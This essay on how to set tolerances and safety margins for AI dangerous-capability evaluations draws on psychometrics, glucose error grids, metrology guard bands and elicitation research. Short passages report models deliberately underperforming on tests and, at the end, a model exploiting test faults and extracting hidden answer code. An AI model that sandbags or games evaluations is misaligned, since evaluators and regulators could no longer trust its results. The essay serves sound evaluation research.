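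Desai and colleagues also used a check that evaluators could apply to any two tests with right and wrong answers. They fitted two statistical models, one that gave each AI model a single ability for both tests and one that gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well each statistical model predicted answers left out of the fitting. Separate abilities hardly improved the predictions for reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. They helped most when one benchmark measured whether models refuse harmful requests and the other measured whether they refuse harmless ones.

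### Converting one scale to the other

If two methods measure the same ability on different scales, evaluators can link the scores. In the invented example, a score on method B converts to method A's scale as (B + 18) / 1.4, so 66 becomes 60 and 24 becomes 30. Evaluators who don't know the underlying formulas can estimate the conversion from models that both methods have scored:

converted score = mean of A + (SD of A / SD of B) × (B − mean of B)

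This formula always produces a number, even if B is a typing test and A is a virology exam, so linking cannot show that two methods measure the same ability. The formula is also unreliable outside the ability range of the models used to derive it, so models with abilities between 2 and 3 provide little evidence about the conversion at 4, where the threshold lies. Some scatter remains after linking, so evaluators still need a tolerance for it.

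Linking models with people is harder, because the questions that both groups answer may work differently in each. Simulating the people with language models may not solve this. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes simulated students that preserved the order of the questions' difficulty but missed the actual values with a root-mean-square error of 1.90, on a scale from −2 to 2. On a Brazilian school test with 1,031 questions, ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty. A human baseline based on such simulations could be far too high.

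### The test of invariance has a tolerance too

With real data, two sets of loadings are never exactly equal, so researchers must decide how much difference to accept. They fit the factor model once with separate loadings for each group and once with equal loadings, and check how much worse the second version fits. A chi-square test can answer this, but in a large sample it detects differences too small to matter. Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI):

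CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀)

The numerator measures the misfit of the factor model, and the denominator measures the misfit of a baseline model in which all the questions are unrelated. A CFI of 0.95 means that the factor model has 5% of the baseline model's misfit. The usual rule is that invariance fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 when researchers require the loadings, or later the intercepts, to be equal.

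*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* traces this rule to simulations by Fang Fang Chen. The rule applies to samples of more than 300 and comes with limits on two other measures of fit. Simulations can show how often a cut-off detects differences the researcher built into the data, but not whether a difference that passes would lead to a wrong decision about a patient, a student or an AI model. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses the rule but acknowledges that researchers do not agree on the best indices or on the cut-offs.

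In practice, researchers also treat the rule as flexible. *The Italian language postpartum specific anxiety scale* accepted invariance although the CFI fell by 0.02 at the metric step and 0.011 at the scalar step, because two other measures were within their limits. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI* compared students at different types of university in Peru. The chi-square test rejected scalar invariance (p = 0.020), but the CFI did not change, so the paper assumed invariance "in a practical sense". That was reasonable with 820 students and so small a change in fit. But this flexibility means supporters of the third view also have to defend a tolerance, and theirs has no obvious meaning in points on a capability test.

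### Human questionnaires and AI models

Most of the evidence on invariance between people and AI models comes from personality questionnaires. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave one to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. People's answers fall into five groups, such as extraversion and agreeableness, but none of the three models' answers showed this structure, so even configural invariance failed. The position paper gives the example of the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in their answers (0.60²). Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only 6%.

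*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models with nearly 21,000 people and identified a likely cause. Questionnaires contain opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second, and for neuroticism the correlation between the two was −0.82. Among the models it was +0.68, because some tended to choose high numbers and others low ones, whatever the statement. Under Meyer and colleagues' assumptions, the share of the variation due to this habit is (1 + correlation) / 2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models.

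*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports mixed results for language models imitating particular people. Some models reached configural invariance with humans, while others failed on a few questions.

A test designed for AI can also fail. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as excessive refusals. The models' answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. Consistent scores are therefore weak evidence that a test measures what its designers intended.

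This evidence is weaker for capabilities. A test of laboratory knowledge has correct answers, so a habit of agreeing with everything cannot by itself produce a high score. However, the same score may predict practical skill in people but not in models. A virologist who can answer obscure questions about a procedure has usually also carried it out, while a model may have learned only the text. The same problem arises when evaluators compare written biology tests with laboratory trials. Sühr and colleagues doubt that invariance holds even between AI models. MMLU, a popular general knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so training on legal texts could raise a model's average without making it more capable in general.

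### Seven models score the same transcripts

The most direct evidence about autograders comes from finance. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven language models from different developers the same instructions for scoring 1,946 earnings call transcripts on 13 measures, including sentiment, clarity and political risk. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.52 across all measures. The average for each measure ranged from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for the share of words that gave specific information, such as names and dates.

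Boustanifar and Mansouri then divided the variation in scores into three parts. On average, 34% came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33% from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32% from particular models reacting differently to particular transcripts. Subtracting each model's average would remove the second part, much as evaluators could subtract autograder P's 15 points. But the differences the models agreed on would still make up only about half of the remaining variation (34 / 66).

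Some of the disagreement was about what the terms meant. Two models detected the same discussion of tariffs in a Best Buy call, but one gave it 0.75 for political risk and the other gave it 0. More precise instructions did not solve the problem. The measure of specific information had an explicit counting rule, yet the median count ranged from 12 items with one model to 100 with another. Some models also got the length of the text wrong by a factor of ten.

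Averaging all seven models helped with rankings more than with scores. Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated two kinds of reliability:

reliability of rankings = T / (T + R/7)

reliability of score levels = T / (T + M/7 + R/7)

T is the variance due to transcripts, M the variance due to consistently high or low scorers, and R the rest. At a standard of 0.80, the average was reliable enough to rank transcripts on ten of the 13 measures, but its level was reliable on only five. They note that a fixed threshold depends on the level being reliable. A developer that replaces the model behind its autograder should therefore not assume that an old cut-off still applies.

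The seven were inexpensive models from 2025. When Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google, the correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the specific-information measure and from 0.68 to 0.73 on clarity. But models can agree and still be wrong. The seven agreed most about sentiment, but their average had a correlation of only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words. The word count may be the less accurate of the two.

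### Objections and replies

The obvious practical objection is that there are too few AI models. Chen's cut-offs are meant for samples of more than 300 test-takers, while Meyer and colleagues had 56 models and Contreras had 25. Public leaderboards list thousands, but many of those are variants of a few originals, and hardly any are close to having a dangerous capability. Contreras partly answered the objection by repeating the analysis with one developer's models left out at a time, and found mostly the same structure. This shows that the result did not depend on any one company, but it might still not hold for a new kind of model.

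Critics can also object that AI models are not a population in the way that Italian mothers or Peruvian students are. Sühr and colleagues treated 100 runs of GPT-4 as 100 people, but they admit this is disputable and leave open whether a model should count as an individual, a population or something else. They also point out that AI researchers, unlike psychologists, can change the test-taker and measure the effect. Evaluators could train one model on more and more of the relevant biology and test it with both methods after each step. If its scores on method B rise 1.4 times as fast as its scores on method A, evaluators have learned the ratio of the loadings without needing a population, provided the training did not also change something else, such as the model's fluency.

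Others consider the standard too strict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that personality tests often fail invariance between human populations, so a failure is weak evidence of how well a model imitates people. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the political scientist Christian Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement, and his own widely used index of values does not meet it across countries. A supporter of the standard can reply that the level of invariance needed depends on the comparison. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires a formal test of invariance for comparing scores between groups, such as people and models, but treats differences between prompts or model versions as a reliability issue.

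The objection to borrowed cut-offs is harder to answer, because nobody has shown what a drop of 0.01 in the CFI means for a dangerous capability. Evaluators could instead report how much the failure of invariance changes scores near the threshold. In the invented example, the two methods differ by 6 points when method A gives a score of 60, and a developer or regulator can judge whether that difference matters at that score.

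## Fourth view: the tolerance should follow from the decision and the cost of errors

On the fourth view, a difference between two methods matters only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards if it scores 50 or more. If a quick test gives a model 12 and a thorough test gives it 24, the gap is 12 points, but the developer would release the model either way. If another model scores 47 and 53, the gap is only 6 points, but the choice of test determines whether it needs stronger safeguards, so no single tolerance suits both models.

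The methods for this view come from medicine and from metrology, the science of measurement. The closest equivalent in AI is the safety margin in the EU's Code, but Samwald and colleagues give no formula for it.

### Judging a glucose reading by the treatment it leads to

The error grid in the glucose meter standard follows this principle. Clarke and colleagues proposed the first such grid in 1987. Each point pairs a meter's reading with the reference value and falls into one of five zones. The middle column below follows the description in *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo*, and the right-hand column adds a possible AI equivalent.

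| Zone | Glucose reading | Possible equivalent in a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within 20% of the reference value | Nearly equal scores |
| B | Further off, but the treatment is still right | A larger gap, but the same decision |
| C | Leads to unnecessary treatment | Safeguards that the model doesn't need |
| D | Looks normal although glucose is too high or too low | Release of a dangerous model without safeguards |
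| E | Leads to treatment for the opposite problem | None, because only high capability is dangerous |

An error of 50 mg/dL can be harmless or dangerous on this grid. If the true value is 150 and the meter shows 200, the error falls in Zone B. If the true value is 60 and the meter shows 110, it falls in Zone D, because the patient's glucose is too low and the reading looks normal.

The boundaries between zones rest on expert opinion. Parkes and colleagues based a revised grid in 2000 on a survey of 100 endocrinologists, and *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (2024) drew on 89 experts in glucose monitoring. But these experts judged how an error would affect a patient, and they know more about that than about how many points of difference are acceptable in the abstract.

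The same meter can also need different tolerances for different patients. Parkes and colleagues made separate grids for type 1 and type 2 diabetes because, as *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* explains, people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors. Nobody has made a grid for newborns. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* used the type 1 grid and warned that this grid may misjudge the accuracy newborns need. AI evaluators should be equally careful about using a tolerance set for a biology threshold on a cybersecurity threshold.

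An error grid can also reveal serious errors that a good average hides. *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* tested a method that estimates glucose without a blood sample. The method's estimates fell in Zones A and B 99.1% of the time, but the remaining 0.9% were all in Zone D, at very high and very low glucose levels where the researchers had little data. Similarly, if evaluators validate a capability test mostly on weak models, a good average can hide serious errors on strong ones.

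### Guard bands and the two kinds of error

Factories and laboratories often have to decide from uncertain measurements whether an item meets a limit. The standard guidance is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It distinguishes false acceptance, which is passing an item that breaks the limit, from false rejection, which is failing an item that meets it. For a capability threshold, false acceptance means treating a dangerous model as below the threshold, and false rejection means treating a safe model as above it.

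The simplest rule is to accept every score below the threshold. But a model that scores just below it then has almost a 50% chance of really being above. To reduce this risk, evaluators can leave a guard band, which is a distance between the threshold and the highest score they accept:

highest accepted score = threshold − z × u

Here u is the standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the errors in the score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, z is 1.64 for a 5% risk of false acceptance at the limit, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. An engineering standard that OIML cites uses a guard band of 2u by default, which limits the risk to 2.3%.

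A guard band on the other side of the limit protects against false rejection. In one of OIML's examples, police measure speeds with a radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

Reducing one risk increases the other unless the measurement improves. In another example, a machine makes 100 resistors, of which 10 are outside the specification. With a narrow guard band, the inspectors accept only one of those 10, but they also reject 7 of the 90 good ones, which make up 44% of the 16 resistors they reject.

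### A threshold of 50 points

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model needs stronger safeguards if its true score is 50 or more, and that a thorough test has a standard uncertainty of 4 points. If the developer wants at most a 5% risk of false acceptance, the guard band is 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6 points. The developer can then accept scores below about 43.4.

Now suppose the developer uses a lightweight test instead, and its scores scatter around those of the thorough test with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up, so the total uncertainty is √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 points. The guard band grows to 10.5 points and the limit falls to about 39.5. (If part of the 5 points is noise from the thorough test, this calculation counts that noise twice and the limit is stricter than necessary.)

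If the lightweight test's scores are also 8 points too low on average, the limit falls by another 8 points, to about 31.5. Adding 8 points to every score and keeping the limit at 39.5 would have the same effect. OIML's formulas are meant for scores already corrected for any known bias, so a developer that ignored the 8 points would be misusing the formulas.

The table applies each rule to four models. Each percentage is the probability that the model's true score is 50 or more, assuming the developer had no strong expectation before the test.

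| Model's score | No guard band: accept below 50 | Thorough test: accept below 43.4 | Lightweight test with scatter: accept below 39.5 | Lightweight test with scatter and bias: accept below 31.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Accept | Accept (under 0.1%) | Accept (0.1%) | Accept (3%) |
| 38 | Accept | Accept (0.1%) | Accept (3%) | Reject (27%) |
| 42 | Accept | Accept (2%) | Reject (11%) | Reject (50%) |
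| 48 | Accept | Reject (31%) | Reject (38%) | Reject (83%) |

A score of 42 can therefore mean a 2% chance that the model is dangerous or a 50% chance, depending on the test that produced it.

These limits also give a tolerance for the gap between the two tests. On the thorough test, scores below 43.4 are acceptable. A model that scores 30 on the lightweight test could score 13 points higher on the thorough test without changing the decision. For a model that scores 38, the tolerance is about 5 points, and for one that scores 42 it is just over 1 point. For a model that scores 48, only a thorough score at least 4.6 points lower would change the decision. On this view, the tolerance is different for every model and applies in only one direction.

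A regulator might need a guard band on the other side. If the Commission wanted to be 95% sure that a released model was above the threshold before it imposed a fine, it would need a thorough score of at least 56.6. If a model scored between 43.4 and 56.6, neither the developer nor the Commission could show whether it was safe enough. Such a case would stay unresolved unless the rules specified who has to prove what.

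### How many safe models would fail?

The downside of a guard band depends on how many models are near the threshold. Imagine 1,000 models whose true scores average 40, with a standard deviation of 10. About 159 of them are at or above the threshold of 50. The developers use the thorough test, which has an uncertainty of 4 points.

| | No guard band | Guard band of 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models accepted | 30 | 2 |
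| Safe models rejected | 47 | 218 |

The guard band prevents 28 false acceptances but causes 171 more false rejections, or about six for each dangerous model caught. In this example, it is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about six times as bad as restricting a safe one.

A more precise test would reduce both kinds of error. To accept the model that scored 48 while keeping the risk at 5%, the developer would need to reduce the uncertainty from 4 points to about 1.2. If all the uncertainty came from the choice of questions, this would take about 11 times as many questions. More questions would not reduce uncertainty from weak elicitation or a faulty rubric.

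### When a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm

The 5% risk in the worked case is a convention. Evaluators can replace it with a figure based on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, and let missing a dangerous model be k times as costly as a false alarm. Accepting the model has an expected cost of p × k, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Accepting is better if:

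p × k < 1 − p, or p < 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 10, the developer should accept a model only if p is below 1/11, or 9.1%. The corresponding z is 1.34, so the guard band for the thorough test is 5.3 points and the limit is 44.7. This is less strict than the 5% rule, which is best only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The 5% rule is too lenient for anyone who considers a biological attack more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard.

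| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Highest acceptable p | Limit, thorough test | Limit, lightweight test with scatter | Limit, lightweight test with scatter and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 44.7 | 41.5 | 33.5 |
| 19 times | 5% | 43.4 | 39.5 | 31.5 |
| 100 times | 1% | 40.7 | 35.1 | 27.1 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 37.6 | 30.2 | 22.2 |

Choosing the cost ratio is a value judgement about how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against delayed research, lost revenue and biologists who can't get help with legitimate work. The threshold is also partly a value judgement, because it depends on how much help society is willing to let a potential attacker get. OIML treats both the limit and the width of the guard band as "business or policy decisions".

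The uncertainty, the scatter and the bias are empirical, so evaluators can estimate them and outsiders can check the estimates. The developer's expectations before the test are harder to classify, because a forecast is a factual claim but a developer can easily choose a convenient one. Suppose its forecasts suggested a true score of about 55 for the new model, with a standard deviation of 10, and the thorough test then gives 42. Combining the two by Bayes' theorem gives an estimate of 43.8 and raises the probability that the model is above the threshold from 2.3% to 4.7%.

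Developers can also use these costs to decide when a second test is worth running. With a ratio of 10, a model that scores 42 on the unbiased lightweight test has an expected cost of 1.06 false alarms if the developer accepts it and 0.89 if the developer rejects it. A perfect second test would remove the smaller cost, so it would be worth up to 0.89 false alarms. For a model that scores 30, it would be worth only about 0.009. Developers should therefore use their limited expert time on models whose quick results leave the decision in doubt.

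### How small margins add up

A tolerance that is harmless in one comparison can cause problems when evaluators use it repeatedly. Medical researchers call this problem "biocreep" in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by more than a set margin. If it isn't, doctors may adopt it, perhaps because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Researchers may then compare the next treatment with this slightly worse one. After several rounds, they could declare a useless or harmful treatment effective.

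For AI, the danger is a gradual increase in capability. Suppose a fully assessed model has a true score of 40, and developers accept a new model if it is at most 2 points more capable than the last. Five successive models could have true scores of 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50. The fifth reaches the threshold, although each model was within 2 points of the one before it.

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson list several factors that may influence the speed of the drift, including the effects of the new treatments and how they change over time, and the choice of comparison treatment. The first factor is less favourable in AI than in medicine. New drugs may be better or worse than old ones, so some of the steps cancel out, but developers usually try to make each model more capable than the last.

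The statistical rule also affects how large a true difference can pass. Suppose the developer accepts any *measured* lead of up to 2 points on a 300-question benchmark, where the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.7 points. A model with a true lead of 6 points would still pass about 14% of the time, so the true leads accepted over five comparisons could total more than 10 points.

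A proper non-inferiority test is stricter, because the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the true lead is below 2 points. On the same benchmark, the new model would have to score about 4 points *below* the old one, which makes a long upward drift very unlikely. But with a very large benchmark, each new model could be 1.9 points more capable than the last and still pass, so capability could keep rising in small steps even though better measurement prevents large ones.

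### Can the drift happen under the Code of Practice?

The Code's route for "similarly safe or safer" models resembles a non-inferiority trial, with the safe reference model in place of the current treatment. Drift is possible only if a model that a developer has accepted by this route can become the reference for the next one.

A new model cannot qualify by having been on the market before July 2025, so it can qualify only if it has completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The Code doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped parts of the process, such as external evaluation, can meet this condition.

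There is a good argument that it can't. If a reference model loses its status, a developer that relied on it may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process for the newer model. This wording implies that the newer model had not completed the full process. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an independent evaluator, supports this reading. It provides for full assessments only for risks where a model is *not* similarly safe or safer, so a model accepted by the shorter route would not have had one. On this reading, all five models in the example would be compared with the original score of 40, and none could exceed 42.

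A developer could reply that the Code requires the full process before any model goes on the market, and that the exemption from external evaluation is part of that process. A model that used the exemption would then have completed the full process and could become the next reference. METR's template largely repeats the Code's condition for reference models and doesn't address this argument. The AI Office could settle the question in its guidance. When the Code came out, its chairs asked for continuing guidance and suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, in a statement reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

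If the looser reading is right, the other conditions on reference models offer only partial protection. The rule against using reference models whose risks appear unacceptable may not exclude a model until it is already close to the threshold. The developer also checks for known differences only against the immediate reference, so each difference may seem minor.

Under either reading, developers must also compare every new model with their risk tiers and include a safety margin, which protects better than these conditions do. With a limit of 43.4 and accurate scores, the first model in the chain would pass at 42 and the second would fail at 44. This protection works only if the developer tests each model thoroughly, and no external evaluator has to check the results for these models.

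A simple remedy would be to measure the total increase since the last fully assessed model and apply one margin to it. Developers would have to keep the old model available and retest it whenever they changed their benchmarks or improved their elicitation. Otherwise, they could not tell how much of a higher score came from the new model rather than from the changes in testing.

### Unknown costs

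Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a pandemic that a model might help cause, or from a cure delayed because a model refused to help researchers. So critics can fairly say that a cost ratio of 10 or 100 suggests more precision than anyone has.

But evaluators who leave the ratio out are still choosing one. With an unbiased test and no guard band, they act as if the two errors were equally bad, which hardly anyone believes about biological weapons. The limit also changes fairly slowly with the ratio. For the thorough test, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 lowers the limit by 4 points, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 lowers the limit by another 3. People who disagree greatly about how much worse one error is than the other may therefore agree about a model that scores 30.

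This reply is weaker for extreme ratios. A ratio of 1,000 requires evaluators to know which scores leave only a 0.1% chance of danger, and they can't learn that from a few comparisons. If they estimated the uncertainty of 4 points from only ten measurements, OIML's approach for small samples would replace 3.09 with 4.30, and the limit would fall from 37.6 to 32.8. Even that limit assumes normally distributed errors. A test that completely misses a capability, for example because the model deliberately underperforms, produces a much larger error than this allows.

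### Thresholds without numbers

Guard bands were designed for quantities such as the width of a part or the concentration of mercury in water. OIML's methods require a numerical limit and a single measurable property with an essentially unique true value, but "meaningful counterfactual assistance" has neither. METR notes that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

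METR's template shows how a developer might set a measurable threshold anyway. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. For biology, the template presumes that a model reaches the tier if its benchmark scores are similar to those of three 2025 models, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. The developers of those three models had taken precautions because the models might have reached a similar threshold. A developer can calculate a guard band for either definition. But the biology cut-off is based on other companies' caution, so a precise guard band around it could make the danger seem better understood than it is.

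Evaluators could include this doubt in the calculation. If they thought the right cut-off was 50 but could easily be 6 points higher or lower, the total uncertainty for the thorough test would be √(4² + 6²), or 7.2 points, and the limit would fall to about 38.1. This goes beyond OIML's method, which treats the cut-off as fixed and keeps doubt about where it belongs separate from measurement uncertainty. Separating them is useful because a developer can reduce the 4 points with a better test but needs evidence about real-world harm to reduce the 6.

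### If most new models fail

Wide guard bands could make the test useless for the most capable models. If all of them score between 35 and 60, the biased lightweight test can't clear any of them. Developers would then restrict some models that are safe, and the test would no longer help them decide which models need the most attention.

A failed lightweight test doesn't have to lead to restrictions, though. OIML mentions a further measurement as an alternative to accepting or rejecting an item, and the models that scored 38 and 42 might well pass the thorough test. If a model fails that too, the developer has too little evidence that it is below the threshold. Extra safeguards are then a reasonable response, much as OpenAI acts on levels that it cannot rule out. But this approach only works if a precise enough test exists. If even the best test has an uncertainty of 10 points, a guard band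 at a 5% risk is over 16 points wide, and many safe models will fail however hard their developers work.

### Developers who choose their own inputs

A developer that wanted to release the model with a thorough score of 48 could do so simply by judging a miss to be only twice as bad as a false alarm. It would then accept any model with less than a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold, so the limit would rise to 48.3 and the model would pass. The developer could also narrow the guard band by reporting a smaller uncertainty.

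The incentives are worse than in a typical factory. OIML calls the risk of false acceptance the consumer's risk and the risk of false rejection the producer's risk, after the party each error usually hurts. Two companies trading resistors can agree on a rule for dividing these risks, but the people who would suffer from a biological attack have no such agreement with an AI developer. The developer bears most of the losses from a delayed release but only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

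One answer is to divide the choices among regulators, developers and outside evaluators. A regulator could set the cost ratio or an acceptable level of risk. METR's template cites a possible example of such a level, at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Developers would estimate the bias and uncertainty of their tests, and outside evaluators would check these estimates on models that both groups had tested. As with a tolerance fixed in advance, developers would have to submit their estimates before they saw the new model's score.

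## Fifth view: the strongest credible result should count, whether or not the others agree

Suppose a model scores 22 on the protocol test with a simple prompt, 35 with more careful instructions, and 58 when it can search the literature and revise its plan. If stronger safeguards start at 50, the average of 38 would not trigger them. On the fifth view, the developer should ignore the average and act on the 58, provided the result is real, because someone trying to misuse the model would use whatever worked best.

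A model that writes a workable protocol has shown that it can do so with at least one setup. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may have chosen a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computation. Capability in this sense is a maximum:

capability = highest expected score across all the setups a relevant user could try

Evaluators can try only some of those setups, so a sound result is a lower bound on the model's capability. The gap between 22 and 58 mostly reflects capability that the simple prompt didn't elicit.

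OpenAI follows this reasoning when it treats test results as lower bounds, and the Code of Practice's elicitation requirements are based on it too. In guidelines for testing autonomous AI, METR (2024) tells evaluators who have several versions of a model or its tools to use the highest-performing one. METR argues that thieves or employees might modify the model, and that users of a widely available model will try many approaches. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

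The argument applies to differences in elicitation but not to differences in grading. If an autograder gives a plan 7 out of 10 and a biologist gives the same plan 4, neither has elicited more from the model, so the 7 is not more likely to be right just because it is higher.

### How AISI structures an elicitation experiment

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) summarises a checklist that the institute uses across its work on cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then vary how they use the model. They may:

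- write prompts that encourage it to plan or to break up the task
- give it a command line, a programming tool or internet access
- generate several answers and choose the best
- place it in an agent scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated steps
- have several copies criticise each other's work

The checklist also covers finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help.

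To test whether a gain is real, researchers must keep test material out of the tuning and allow for differences between the tuning tasks and the test tasks. METR's guidelines, like the International Network's, keep the tuning tasks separate from the final test. If the model refuses a task or a bug cuts off its instructions, evaluators may fix the problem even during the final test, since a real user could easily do the same. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, they may work on the error only with the tuning tasks. METR called these recommendations reasoned guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

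AISI's researchers report both negative and positive results, which helps readers judge how much to trust a gain. A gain from the first setup tried is better evidence than the same gain from the twentieth. The summary doesn't prescribe a level of confidence, but evaluators can calculate a confidence interval for the gain. If a new setup raises the success rate from 40% to 52% on 200 held-out tasks, the gain is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 22 points if the two results are independent.

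### How much elicitation has added

According to AISI, research has found elicitation gains comparable to using five to twenty times as much computation in training. Newer studies mostly measure the effect of computation during the test, counted in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models had larger token budgets, could summarise earlier work when they ran short of space, and could submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget.

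| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
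| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A measured elicitation gain therefore means little unless the reader knows the starting budget.

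Cybersecurity provides the evidence closest to a dangerous capability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a collaboration with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run with the larger budget cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so a criminal could get the higher result without much money.

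AISI later estimated each model's time horizon, meaning how long a task can take a human before the model's chance of completing it falls below 80%. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer had set a capability threshold at eight hours, whether these models crossed it would have depended on the token budget.

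Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones. Across the past year's models, AISI's time-horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that bases its safety margin on how much its older models gained from better elicitation may therefore set too small a margin for the next one.

### The highest of several results is usually too high

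If evaluators try five setups and report the best score, they will tend to pick one that was lucky. Suppose all five setups are equally good and each measurement has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so:

expected overstatement = 1.16 × 4 ≈ 4.7 points

The overstatement is 6.2 points with ten setups and 7.5 with twenty. Trying more setups therefore inflates the score more, even if none of the extra setups helps.

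Using the highest result can change a decision. If the model's true score is 46 and the threshold is 50, a single measurement has a 16% chance of reaching the threshold, while the highest of five has a 58% chance.

The bias is smaller when the setups really differ. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 4, the best measured score is on average 6.6 points above the mean of all the setups. Half of that lead is luck, but reporting the mean instead would discard a real gain of 3.3 points. It is better to use the first round only to choose a setup, then measure that setup again on fresh tasks, so that the new score isn't inflated by the luck that got the setup chosen.

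Evaluators can also take a maximum without noticing. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with its best answer in each run. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user without the answer key might not know which answer to keep.

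The credibility of a result also depends on whether real users would get the same feedback as the models did in the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised the models' scores by 25.2 points when they learned after each attempt whether they were right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. The larger gain is credible for an attacker, who can see whether the code broke into a computer, but less credible for a novice with a biological protocol, who may have to run the experiment to find out whether it works.

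### When a high score isn't evidence of the capability

A setup can also score highest because evaluators have tuned it too closely to the test. METR treats a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the held-out tasks as a warning sign, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. Searching for the highest score can likewise select for a grader's mistakes. If an autograder gives credit for steps a plan doesn't contain, as AISI's sometimes did, the setup that produces the most misleading plans may score highest. Experts should therefore regrade a sample of the top-scoring setup's answers, even if they checked the autograder on an earlier setup.

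Cheating has an even larger effect. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test or extracted hidden material, including source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task that the model could complete half the time and got three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
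|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

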